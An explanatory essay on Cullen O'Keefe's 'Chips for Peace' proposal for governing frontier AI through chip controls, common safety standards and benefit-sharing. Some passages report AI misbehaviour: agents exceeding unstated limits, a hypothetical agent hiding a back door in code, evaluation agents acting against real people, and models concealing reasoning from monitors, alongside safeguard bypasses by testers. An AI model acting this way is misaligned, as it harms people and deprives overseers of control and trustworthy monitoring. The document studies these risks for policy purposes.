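# Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal for governing frontier AI

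## The nuclear bargain behind the proposal and the problems it addresses

Chips for Peace is a proposal for an international agreement on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe published it on 10 July 2024 in Lawfare, an American online publication on law and national security. The United States and its allies dominate the supply of the specialised chips these systems depend on, and O'Keefe proposes that they use this position as the basis for the agreement. Members would make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at the forefront of capability, domestically to reduce risks to public safety and global security. They would share the benefits of safe frontier systems broadly, especially with states that would not otherwise gain from them. And they would coordinate, through export controls among other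 tools, to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments.

O'Keefe is research director at the Institute for Law & AI and spent four and a half years in policy and legal roles at OpenAI. Much of the essay builds on earlier work. In the summer of 2020 he published a five-part blog series, *AI Benefits*, which ended with open questions about how to select and govern AI's potential benefits. He later co-authored a 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report on chips as a point of control, led by his former OpenAI colleague Girish Sastry. In *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"*, a Lawfare podcast interview with the law professor Kevin Frazier on 26 July 2024, he called the proposal "not entirely novel" and said it mostly pieced together ideas that had been circulating for a while. He adds the combination,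 and the argument that safety rules, shared benefits and denial of technology work better as one bargain than separately.

### The nuclear model

The name comes from Atoms for Peace, the offer that President Dwight D. Eisenhower made to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The American monopoly on the bomb had ended four years earlier with the first Soviet test, and a previous American proposal for international oversight of atomic energy had failed. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), Eisenhower wanted every country with a nuclear programme to hand some of its materials, including weapons-grade uranium, to a new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency could then pass the material to other countries for peaceful work in fields such as agriculture and medicine. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, by Sophia Hatz,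 a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author, describes this as a grand bargain in which countries would accept oversight and limits on weapons development in return for peaceful nuclear technology and expertise.

The offer also served American interests. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes that it helped legitimise a risky technology, drew public attention from military to peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and helped Washington shape the new world order. She argues more generally that those who write the rules for a technology are also claiming leadership in it. O'Keefe is open about a similar motive, arguing that a credible American plan for sharing AI's gains would serve national security by giving poorer countries an alternative to China-led development programmes.

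The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects its use. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), concluded in 1968 and in force since 1970, turned the bargain into treaty obligations. Carl Robichaud, who funds nuclear security work, sets out the treaty's terms in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. States that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share the technology, and the other signatories agreed not to acquire weapons, with the IAEA providing safeguards. The nuclear states also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline, and the treaty called for technical cooperation on civilian uses.

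At first, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lacked effective verification, and France, China, India, Israel and Pakistan were among the states that stayed out. Exporting states began tightening their rules only in 1974, the year of India's first nuclear test, when they listed the items that required IAEA safeguards and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. After inspectors learned in the 1990s that Iraq had been running a covert weapons programme, the IAEA wrote stricter inspection rules, but these apply only in the 140 or so states that have chosen to accept them.

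Still, President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, and only nine countries have the bomb today. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the treaty. Robichaud divides the credit between alliance guarantees, export rules, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm against acquiring the weapons. He also notes that Atoms for Peace itself sped up the spread of facilities able to make bomb fuel. Chips for Peace has counterparts to the export rules and the inspections, but not to the guarantees with which the United States persuaded its allies to go without nuclear weapons. The norm owed a great deal to the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The treaty's politics have not become any easier either. Mark Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the review conference of May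 2026 deadlocked over Iran. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had each failed over a regional issue too. Six months after the 2026 conference, Mariami Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

O'Keefe says the nuclear bargain only loosely inspired his proposal. For him, the important similarity is that both technologies depend on a scarce physical input with few suppliers. International regulation of atomic energy relies on controlling highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, and his agreement would rely on controlling AI chips. He concedes on the podcast that the comparison is limited, because uranium goes into weapons or power stations while people have chips in their phones and games consoles, so restrictions on chips could intrude much further into ordinary life. A common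 objection is that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses, which AI lacks. Röhrlich disputes that nuclear technology has such a line, writing that most proliferation crises centred on opposing views of where it ran and that states had to negotiate it.

Chips for Peace arguably improves on the NPT in one respect, because it would hold the leading AI states to the same safety standards as every other member from the start. The NPT let the nuclear powers keep their weapons while making an open-ended promise to disarm.

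### Why chips

Compute means computing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Developers need it first for training, in which the chips process enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust the numbers that determine how a model responds. These numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Developers also need compute for inference, which means running a finished model, as happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. O'Keefe can suggest building data centres for inference in countries that would never train a frontier model themselves because, as he explained to Frazier, these centres can be much smaller than those needed for training one.

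AI also needs data and algorithms, but these are easy to copy, and many are already public. Chips are physical goods, and by O'Keefe's figures the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value in their supply chain. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, note that advanced training takes many chips, and that large numbers of chips are easy to detect and count. They also warn that these advantages may not last, since better algorithms could reduce the compute that a dangerous model requires and other countries could build their own chip industries.

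Governments already use this point of control through export controls, which require official permission to sell listed goods or technology abroad. American controls on advanced AI chips date from October 2022. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats them as the beginnings of a de facto nonproliferation regime and proposes extending it through a treaty on chips. This design is close to O'Keefe's third commitment.

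### Three problems and a package

O'Keefe first takes up catastrophe, which could come about through misuse or loss of control. His main example of misuse is biological weapons. The models of mid-2024 gave an attacker little help. When testers at the research organisation RAND used them to plan a simulated attack, the answers were inconsistent, inaccurate or no better than what was on the open internet. He worried about later models. Attackers often lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written instructions leave out, and a model that could troubleshoot in real time might supply it.

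Loss of control concerns agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. Someone who tells an agent to book a family holiday assumes that it will not steal money to buy a first-class ticket. Developers cannot reliably make a system respect every such unstated limit, and this becomes harder as its work becomes too complicated for people to check. In 2024 O'Keefe described general-purpose agents as a hypothesis about where the technology might go, but they have since become ordinary commercial products. He proposes to address both dangers through the commitment to safety regulation, which he limits to global-scale risks. The agreement would not cover models that lack the capabilities to pose such risks, and each member would deal with those models under its own law.

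Shared prosperity is hard to achieve because the economics of AI favour early entrants. When O'Keefe spoke to Frazier, the cost of training a frontier model was approaching hundreds of millions of dollars, while serving one more customer costs very little. Industries with that cost structure tend to concentrate, and AI may concentrate further than most because a model that writes good software can help build its successor. If AI also replaces human labour, the large majority of people, who could not live off their financial assets, may struggle to earn enough. O'Keefe considers it a moral imperative to use the gains from AI to lift the whole world economy. The proposal therefore includes a commitment to benefit-sharing, under which the states that profit most from frontier AI would have to fund programmes for the others.

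The remaining problem is coordination between states. A single government could regulate its developers sensibly and spread the gains at home, but AI development is global. Other governments may relax their laws to attract capital and talent, or build their own systems, and a catastrophe that starts under lax rules would cross borders. O'Keefe's matching commitment, nonproliferation, addresses only part of this problem. It would keep chips and high-risk models from non-members, but would not stop a member from regulating its own companies too lightly. For that, he relies on common standards, compliance checks and the threat of expulsion.

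The proposal's three commitments to safety regulation, benefit-sharing and nonproliferation support one another. Safety rules and export restrictions burden a country with no frontier AI industry, which has little say over the technology that makes them necessary, so it receives a share of the benefits in return for accepting them. Nonproliferation protects the agreement, because a developer that could get the same chips in a non-member state could escape the safety rules, and a state that could get them without joining would have less reason to join. It also provides the sanction for cheating, since an expelled member would lose access to frontier hardware and software.

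On the podcast, Frazier raised with O'Keefe the charge that rich states would be denying others the chance to lead in AI while asking for their trust, a kind of technological neocolonialism. Benefit-sharing is most of the proposal's answer to this charge. O'Keefe said he took it very seriously and had put benefit-sharing ahead of nonproliferation for that reason. He also replied that the present course is unjust in its own way, since the Global North stands to keep much of the benefit while the whole world carries the catastrophic risk. And he thinks it unrealistic to expect the United States to simply impose its will without offering anything.

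This is a reasonable defence of the design, but it depends on quantities that O'Keefe does not estimate. The benefits to each state would have to exceed what it gives up by joining, and compare well with what China offers on easier terms. The interdependence also makes the whole design depend on members' ability to withhold chips. If excluded states could make or buy equivalent ones, expulsion would be a much weaker threat, and members would be sharing benefits with few conditions attached.

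### Uptake since 2024

The proposal's readers have mainly been researchers and lawyers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) includes it in a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and the blog series on Atoms for Peace titles its second part "Chips for Peace?". Barnett and Scher list the essay as reading on how to share AI's benefits in their agenda, which favours an eventual international halt to frontier development, a much more drastic aim than O'Keefe's. In JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a master's student at Harvard Law School endorsed the framework but asked what the leading countries would gain by giving away their most advanced technology.

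No government appears to have adopted Chips for Peace. The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on AI chip exports, two days before it was due to take effect, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation, as the think tank NIPP (2026) recounts. China responded in July 2025 with a plan for its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which also promises technology sharing and international cooperation. Diplomats have nonetheless taken up parts of O'Keefe's subject. Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). When France convened advanced economies later that year, their AI talks covered child safety, supply-chain security, incident sharing and infrastructure, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals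 a widening US-China divide* records.

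## Common safety rules and how compliance would be checked

Each member state would make sure that every frontier system developed or deployed on its territory meets common standards. O'Keefe limits this safety commitment to global-scale risks.

Under "Chips for Peace", governments would first monitor the companies whose data centres supply computing power on the scale that frontier training needs. Those companies' records should let a regulator identify who is probably building a frontier model, and most other AI developers would face few constraints. Testers would then examine the frontier models for specific dangerous capabilities before deployment. Models without such capabilities would be left to national policy. Clear rules would determine whether and how developers may deploy the rest. O'Keefe expects basic technical safeguards and ordinary law enforcement to be enough in many cases,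 but says others may need more restrictive treatment, which he does not specify.

Compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators use it because a model's capabilities often become clear only after training, or even after release, and governments need something they can measure beforehand. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. O'Keefe would use compute to identify developers, then test their models' capabilities to decide which need further rules. A large but harmless model would therefore escape those rules, but a dangerous model trained with little compute might escape them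 too.

Belfield proposes that regulators step in earlier. Developers would notify the government before a frontier training run. Later, they would have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do for power stations, and eventually they might need permission to begin. One reason to start early is that thieves can steal a model before its developer releases it. When he wrote, no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee.

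Testing before deployment can also do harm. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Most testing resumed only after staff had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how they design the tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

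The content of the standards is still undecided, partly because nobody knows how to solve all the safety problems. One unsolved problem is how to check thousands of lines of code written by an agent that might have hidden a back door in them. O'Keefe told Frazier that national and state governments would need to experiment a good deal before anyone knew which rules were worth harmonising.

### Dangerous capabilities and the tests for them

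The RAND exercise that O'Keefe cited in 2024 covered only planning a biological attack, so it could not show whether a model supplies the practical know-how that attackers lack. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

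Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it finished the core sequence. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. There were still signs of a smaller benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. With only nine finishers, the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion, but it does provide evidence against a very large one.

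That evidence concerns the models of mid-2025. In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed them above the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk, at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that they fell short of its higher threshold, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A developer's judgement is a different kind of evidence from a measured result with novices, but if it is right, O'Keefe's remark that current models are not very useful to attackers is out of date, and his proposed agreement would already have something to regulate.

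The way Anthropic releases its Claude Fable and Mythos models is close to what O'Keefe had in mind. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. But Anthropic decides what to restrict, and it can change those restrictions. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in the same month the company cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. That change may well have been sensible, but under Chips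 for Peace it would have had to meet a standard that also applied to Anthropic's competitors.

Safeguards are improving but are still not secure. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers still found a way to bypass the protections of every system they tested.

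Overseeing AI models after release is becoming harder. Developers commonly use one model to monitor another's actions and the written reasoning in which it plans them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and are better able to control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had anticipated. These findings matter mostly for the models that O'Keefe would allow onto the market with safeguards. If monitors catch less, regulators have to rely more on the test before deployment or restrict more models than he expected.

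### One set of standards, many national laws

O'Keefe wants common rules because developers could otherwise move to the country with the weakest rules. He told Frazier that harmonising domestic safety rules "of whatever sort" was the main idea of the proposal. Belfield compares a state that hosts unregulated training to a tax haven and calls it a "compute haven". He also thinks harmonisation would benefit companies, because they would not have to report the same facts in many different formats.

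O'Keefe proposes an intergovernmental organisation that issues standards. The standards would not bind states directly; members would negotiate them and then write them into their own law. His models are the IAEA's safety standards and the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. An international regulator with direct authority over AI companies would be the simplest solution, but O'Keefe considers it out of reach because states guard their sovereignty over domestic industry.

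The organisation's own experts would check compliance through inspections or evaluations, as the IAEA's do. Members would also assess one another, as they do in the IAEA and the FATF. The most influential members, especially the United States, would use intelligence, law enforcement beyond their borders and diplomacy to find lapses and press for corrections. A state that still did not comply would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software.

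Belfield distinguishes bodies that certify a jurisdiction, such as the FATF, from those that monitor individual projects and facilities, such as the IAEA, though he regards this as a spectrum. Reviewers who look at a jurisdiction can establish that it has a law, a regulator and a record of enforcement, but they are less likely to discover a secret training run. O'Keefe borrows from both models and leaves open how far inspectors could go inside a company's data centre. Their access will be contentious. In the 1990s, according to Belfield, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The IAEA agreed its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

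Some of the groundwork exists. AISI agreed in May 2026 to work with its Australian counterpart on best practice in evaluation, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on safe AI development in June. Belfield expects standards to come from this sort of cooperation, with institutes agreeing on the best way to run a test and governments then adopting it in their own rules. Shared standards would still fall far short of an organisation that can inspect its members.

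### Belfield's version: compliance before chips

Belfield's design has the same elements but links them more closely. An International AI Agency would develop safeguards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Parties to an accompanying Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The agreement is modelled on the article of the NPT that forbids exports of nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards. A state that later met the standards could have the decision reconsidered.

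In O'Keefe's outline, a member loses access after it is caught breaking the rules and the other members agree to expel it. Belfield would instead require an importing state to show that it complies before it can accumulate the chips. That seems the stronger arrangement, since the state would not get the chips if there were doubt or deadlock over its compliance. The agency would also have more responsibility, because its verdict would decide whether a country could build a frontier AI industry.

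An expelled state would presumably keep the chips it already had. Belfield argues that stockpiles lose their value quickly, because new generations of chips arrive within years or even months and a developer without them falls behind. This argument is persuasive for frontier training but less so for inference, since older chips can keep running a model the state already has.

Belfield would track the chips, starting with a registry of sales and transfers, which could work at first with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would later have a chain of custody, so that if one went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Random audits would probably be enough, since a frontier data centre needs so many chips that large-scale diversion would be hard to hide. He estimates that chips of this class make up less than 1 percent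 of high-end chips, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so the scheme would not affect phones and games consoles.

### Verification through the hardware

A registry can tell an inspector who holds a chip but not what it is doing. Both authors therefore look to mechanisms in the hardware itself. Belfield describes several:

- Location checks send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. If the chip is much further away than its owner claims, the answer arrives late.
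- Networking limits restrict how fast chips can exchange data, which prevents a buyer from joining thousands of them into a cluster for frontier training.
- Remote enforcement makes a chip depend on a regularly renewed digital certificate. If the issuer stops renewing it, the chip slows down or stops working.

Auditors could also send challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre to learn whether they are busy, without seeing what they are computing. If the chips are busy when no one has declared a large training run, auditors would have a reason to investigate.

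In 2024 these mechanisms were mostly proposals. O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody knows how robust they can be against a well-resourced adversary, or whether states can verify an agreement without placing unacceptable burdens on themselves and their citizens. A government that holds the chips has plenty of time to tamper with them, so Belfield also wants physical inspections of the mechanisms. With remote enforcement, whoever issues the certificates could switch off another country's data centres, so a state might reasonably hesitate to build its economy on such chips.

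Speed is another problem. Nuclear inspectors use the idea of breakout time, the time a state would need to go from permitted activity to a bomb. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suggests in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that the equivalent for AI could conceivably be hours or minutes for some important changes, although the most dangerous activities might take months. Periodic visits by experts would be of little use against the faster changes. Brundage thinks AI auditors could help inspectors keep up, but he does not claim to know for which risks that would be feasible.

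### Enforcement when a powerful state objects

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) examines what happened after inspectors found violations in several hard cases involving the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

The IAEA can inspect, weigh evidence and report to the UN Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone. Iran ran a secret nuclear programme until Iranian whistleblowers exposed it. The agency then inspected, found a violation and reported it. Sanctions brought Iran to negotiations, and in a deal that took effect in 2016, it accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States badly weakened the deal in 2018 by leaving it and restoring its own sanctions.

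The OPCW has stronger formal powers, including inspections at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 it suspended Syria's privileges for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked stricter measures. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed its own sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation. Wasil concludes that international inspectors provide valuable information, but that enforcement depends on the major powers and compliance will vary with their politics.

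Chips for Peace avoids part of this problem because its members make the chips, and a Russian veto in the Security Council could not stop them from withholding them. The Iranian case also supports O'Keefe's decision not to rely on inspectors alone, since the first evidence came from other sources.

The penalty works much less well against the United States. American companies design the leading chips and build most of the leading models, and American intelligence helps detect violations. If the US government were lenient with its own developers, the other members could hardly threaten to cut the country off from chips and models its own companies produce. The Netherlands and Taiwan have some leverage because chip production depends on their machines and factories, but using it against their main ally would be a drastic step. O'Keefe doesn't specify who would vote on an expulsion or whether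 members could try a milder penalty first.

O'Keefe concedes that his design works best when private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments may commission frontier systems, modify them or build their own, and may find it harder to restrain themselves than to restrain a company. They may also be lenient towards national champions that serve their security goals. Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and companies carry out frontier training in a joint project at highly secure sites. That would leave fewer places to guard and inspect, but the governments writing the standards would also be running the project.

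O'Keefe notes that arms control bodies have persistently struggled for funds and that Chips for Peace would need a sizeable budget. He does not propose a funding mechanism. Peer review might reduce costs if members lent their own experts, but inspecting data centres and testing each new generation of models would require permanent specialist staff, whom AI companies also want to hire.

### American rules since 2024

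The scheme assumes that members have domestic rules to harmonise. O'Keefe told Frazier that he was not particularly optimistic about American institutions, but he hoped that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would bring lawmakers of both parties together.

The White House has since turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published an accord with six AI companies. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary safety practices. It covers internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. The accord had no dates until December, when the White House announced deadlines agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal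 standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same day. Some of the controls concern the loss of control that worried O'Keefe. They are meant to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

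The accord's external audits could develop into the evaluations that Chips for Peace needs. But under the accord the companies hire the auditors and adopt their own internal standards, whereas O'Keefe wants governments to set the rules for deployment. His process begins with monitoring the largest cloud providers, but two of the four he named, Amazon and Microsoft, have not signed the accord. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. When the companies signed, the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

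## Sharing AI's benefits with cooperating states

Under the benefit-sharing commitment, the states that gain most from frontier AI would have a duty to contribute, and members in the Global South would be the main recipients. O'Keefe does not say how large the contributions would be, who would calculate them, or which states besides the United States would have to make them.

O'Keefe lists five forms of help that recipients could choose from. The first is subsidised access to frontier models that developers have already released. The second is help adapting models to local needs, such as improving performance in a national language (in 2024 the models worked best in English) or removing biases picked up from the internet. The third is dedicated inference capacity, with chips reserved for a state's use, possibly in a data centre on its own soil. The last two are cash and domestic capacity-building,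 such as technical training.

O'Keefe offers several options for sharing benefits and leaves the design open. When Frazier asked whether sharing meant revenue or technology, O'Keefe said he was "really not sure" and mainly wanted to start a conversation. He thinks recipients should be "in the driver's seat" in saying what they would find attractive, and should help shape the whole agreement from the beginning. Their needs differ, and some governments in the Global South already feel that the IAEA's aid programmes fell short of their promises.

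Frazier cited the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as a discouraging precedent. It provides for sharing revenue from deep-sea mining in international waters, but nobody had mined there, and he thought few people expected a payout even if somebody did. O'Keefe replied that mined metal has to be divided, whereas copying a model costs very little, though he granted that the data centres to run it are expensive.

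O'Keefe's reasons for sharing AI's benefits favour different recipients. If the aim is to correct AI's tendency to enrich whoever develops it first, the poorest countries should have priority. If it is to make the agreement legitimate and widely obeyed, priority should go to the states whose cooperation matters most, such as those that could host large data centres. He also wants to compete with Chinese aid, and on the podcast he repeated a saying that a Chinese visit brings a hospital and an American one a lecture. That aim favours countries China is already courting, whether or not they are poor.

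### Generous benefits and the risk of defection

O'Keefe's main worry is that a state might leave the agreement and keep what it had received, particularly chips and model weights. The benefits therefore have to strengthen the recipient but still be safe to have shared if it defects. He thinks the proposal may depend on finding technical and political tools that achieve both.

A state may have more reason to leave the agreement if it can keep the benefits it has received. Suppose, using invented numbers that are not O'Keefe's, that a state looks five years ahead. Membership brings it benefits worth 10 a year and burdens of 3 a year, so staying is worth 5 × (10 − 3) = 35. A rival supplier offers benefits worth 5 a year without conditions, so leaving is worth 25 plus the value of whatever the state can keep. If members provided only online access to models, they can cut it off, so leaving is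 worth just 25 and the state stays. If they gave it chips that would be worth 15 to it outside the agreement, leaving is worth 40 and the state does better to leave.

The break-even point is 10. Members could raise it by offering more benefits that stop when the state leaves, but not by shipping more chips, which would also make leaving more attractive. Stockpiled chips no longer make leaving worthwhile once they have lost more than a third of their value, so waiting helps the members if chips lose value as quickly as Belfield expects. A better rival offer lowers the break-even point, and if the offer is above 7 a year, the state leaves even if it keeps nothing.

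O'Keefe's five forms differ a good deal in what they would leave behind:

| Form of help | What a departing state keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised model access | Nothing, once the provider closes the accounts | The state depends on the provider's goodwill |
| Local adaptation | Data and skills, plus the model itself if it has the weights | An adapted model that the provider hosts disappears with the access |
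| Dedicated inference capacity | The chips, if they are on its territory | Chips held abroad are safer for other members but less secure for the state |
| Capacity-building | Trained people and working institutions | It is slow, and trained people may emigrate |
| Cash | Whatever it has already received | Contributors may stop paying, and money can buy chips elsewhere |

The calculation counts a state's departure as the only danger. In practice, the remaining members would care more about what that state took with it, and a small stock of dangerous model weights could matter more than a large sum of money.

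Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, while power-sharing shifts it, for instance by handing over frontier model weights, offensive military technology or a veto on how the leading systems are deployed. The two can overlap, because a large enough irrevocable payment also confers power. O'Keefe mostly proposes sharing benefits, which may satisfy a country that was never going to train a frontier model. A government that would have to give up a serious AI programme would probably want something that still protected it if the United States broke its word, and revocable access does not do that. Paying states to give up such programmes could also encourage others to start them as bargaining chips.

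### Evidence from nuclear aid

Nuclear suppliers faced a similar choice, and political scientists disagree about the results. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), a statistical study of peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements, found that states that received civilian help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and ultimately to acquire them. This was true even of help that suppliers often regard as innocuous, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist.

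Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help, which earlier research had left out. The programme is the closest precedent for O'Keefe's second commitment because the IAEA both inspects states and gives them aid. Brown and Kaplow found a higher risk of proliferation among states that received aid related to the fuel cycle, the processes for making and reprocessing reactor fuel. Such correlations are hard to interpret because a government already considering a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help first.

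Others doubt the danger is so great. Hymans (2011) argued that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper developing countries' capacity to build weapons. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000. In countries with a working power reactor, the chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year was 0.17 percent, compared with 0.25 percent elsewhere. When he also counted countries with reactors under construction, the chance was higher in the reactor group, at 0.51 percent compared with 0.20 percent, but the higher figure represents only about four cases.

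Miller then ran nine statistical models, six of them with controls for economic or political differences between countries. In seven, the estimate suggested that energy programmes made weapons programmes less likely, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine. Miller acknowledges that such tests have limited power because weapons programmes are so rare. His results also do not refute Fuhrmann's, because he counted power reactors and Fuhrmann counted agreements. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement related to nuclear power but never began building a reactor.

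Miller's explanation is more useful for Chips for Peace than his averages. He argues that civilian reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but also attract inspectors and foreign intelligence services and give a state more to lose from sanctions. Suppliers deliberately strengthened these restraints. From 1978 the United States exported nuclear technology only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992. If Miller is right, aid is safer when the recipient continues to need the supplier, as it would with online access to a model.

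Model weights are harder to share safely than civilian reactors because a state that has the weights of a dangerous model already has the dangerous technology. With a reactor, it would still have to produce weapons material and design a bomb, which takes time and may be noticed.

### Later work on what to share

The most detailed work on the options comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three approaches: sharing the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI.

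Sharing resources such as compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods most helps a country that wants its own AI industry, and for the same reason it carries the largest security risk. A developer that shares access to finished systems can keep the model on its own servers, limit how far customers modify it and enforce rules on its use. Recipients can spend money as they choose, but someone has to agree to give it up. Under one scheme, the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and others proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise, before making large profits, to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns in a similar spirit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investment.

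Governments could instead tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, though their record on aid is not encouraging. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid. Another option is an international fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends. The fund would grow with the companies, and so presumably with the disruption they caused.

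Dennis and colleagues also set out five challenges for any of these approaches. One is that sharing may be redundant, because markets could spread AI anyway. When they wrote, a month's use of a leading Claude model, at roughly a million words in and out, cost about $18. That was roughly 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices were falling fast, which weakens the case for subsidising access. But about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet, and cheaper models would not help them. The GovAI researchers therefore recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with narrow applications in fields such as health and farming, which pose little security risk.

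The second challenge is that companies and governments may refuse to bear the cost. Third, sharing may increase risks by putting dangerous systems within reach of more people or by bringing more competitors to the frontier. A lagging state that receives technology that narrows the gap may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Fourth, leading states may hold back whatever they consider strategically valuable, so the most useful capabilities could be the hardest to share. The last challenge is coercion, which concerns the core of O'Keefe's bargain.

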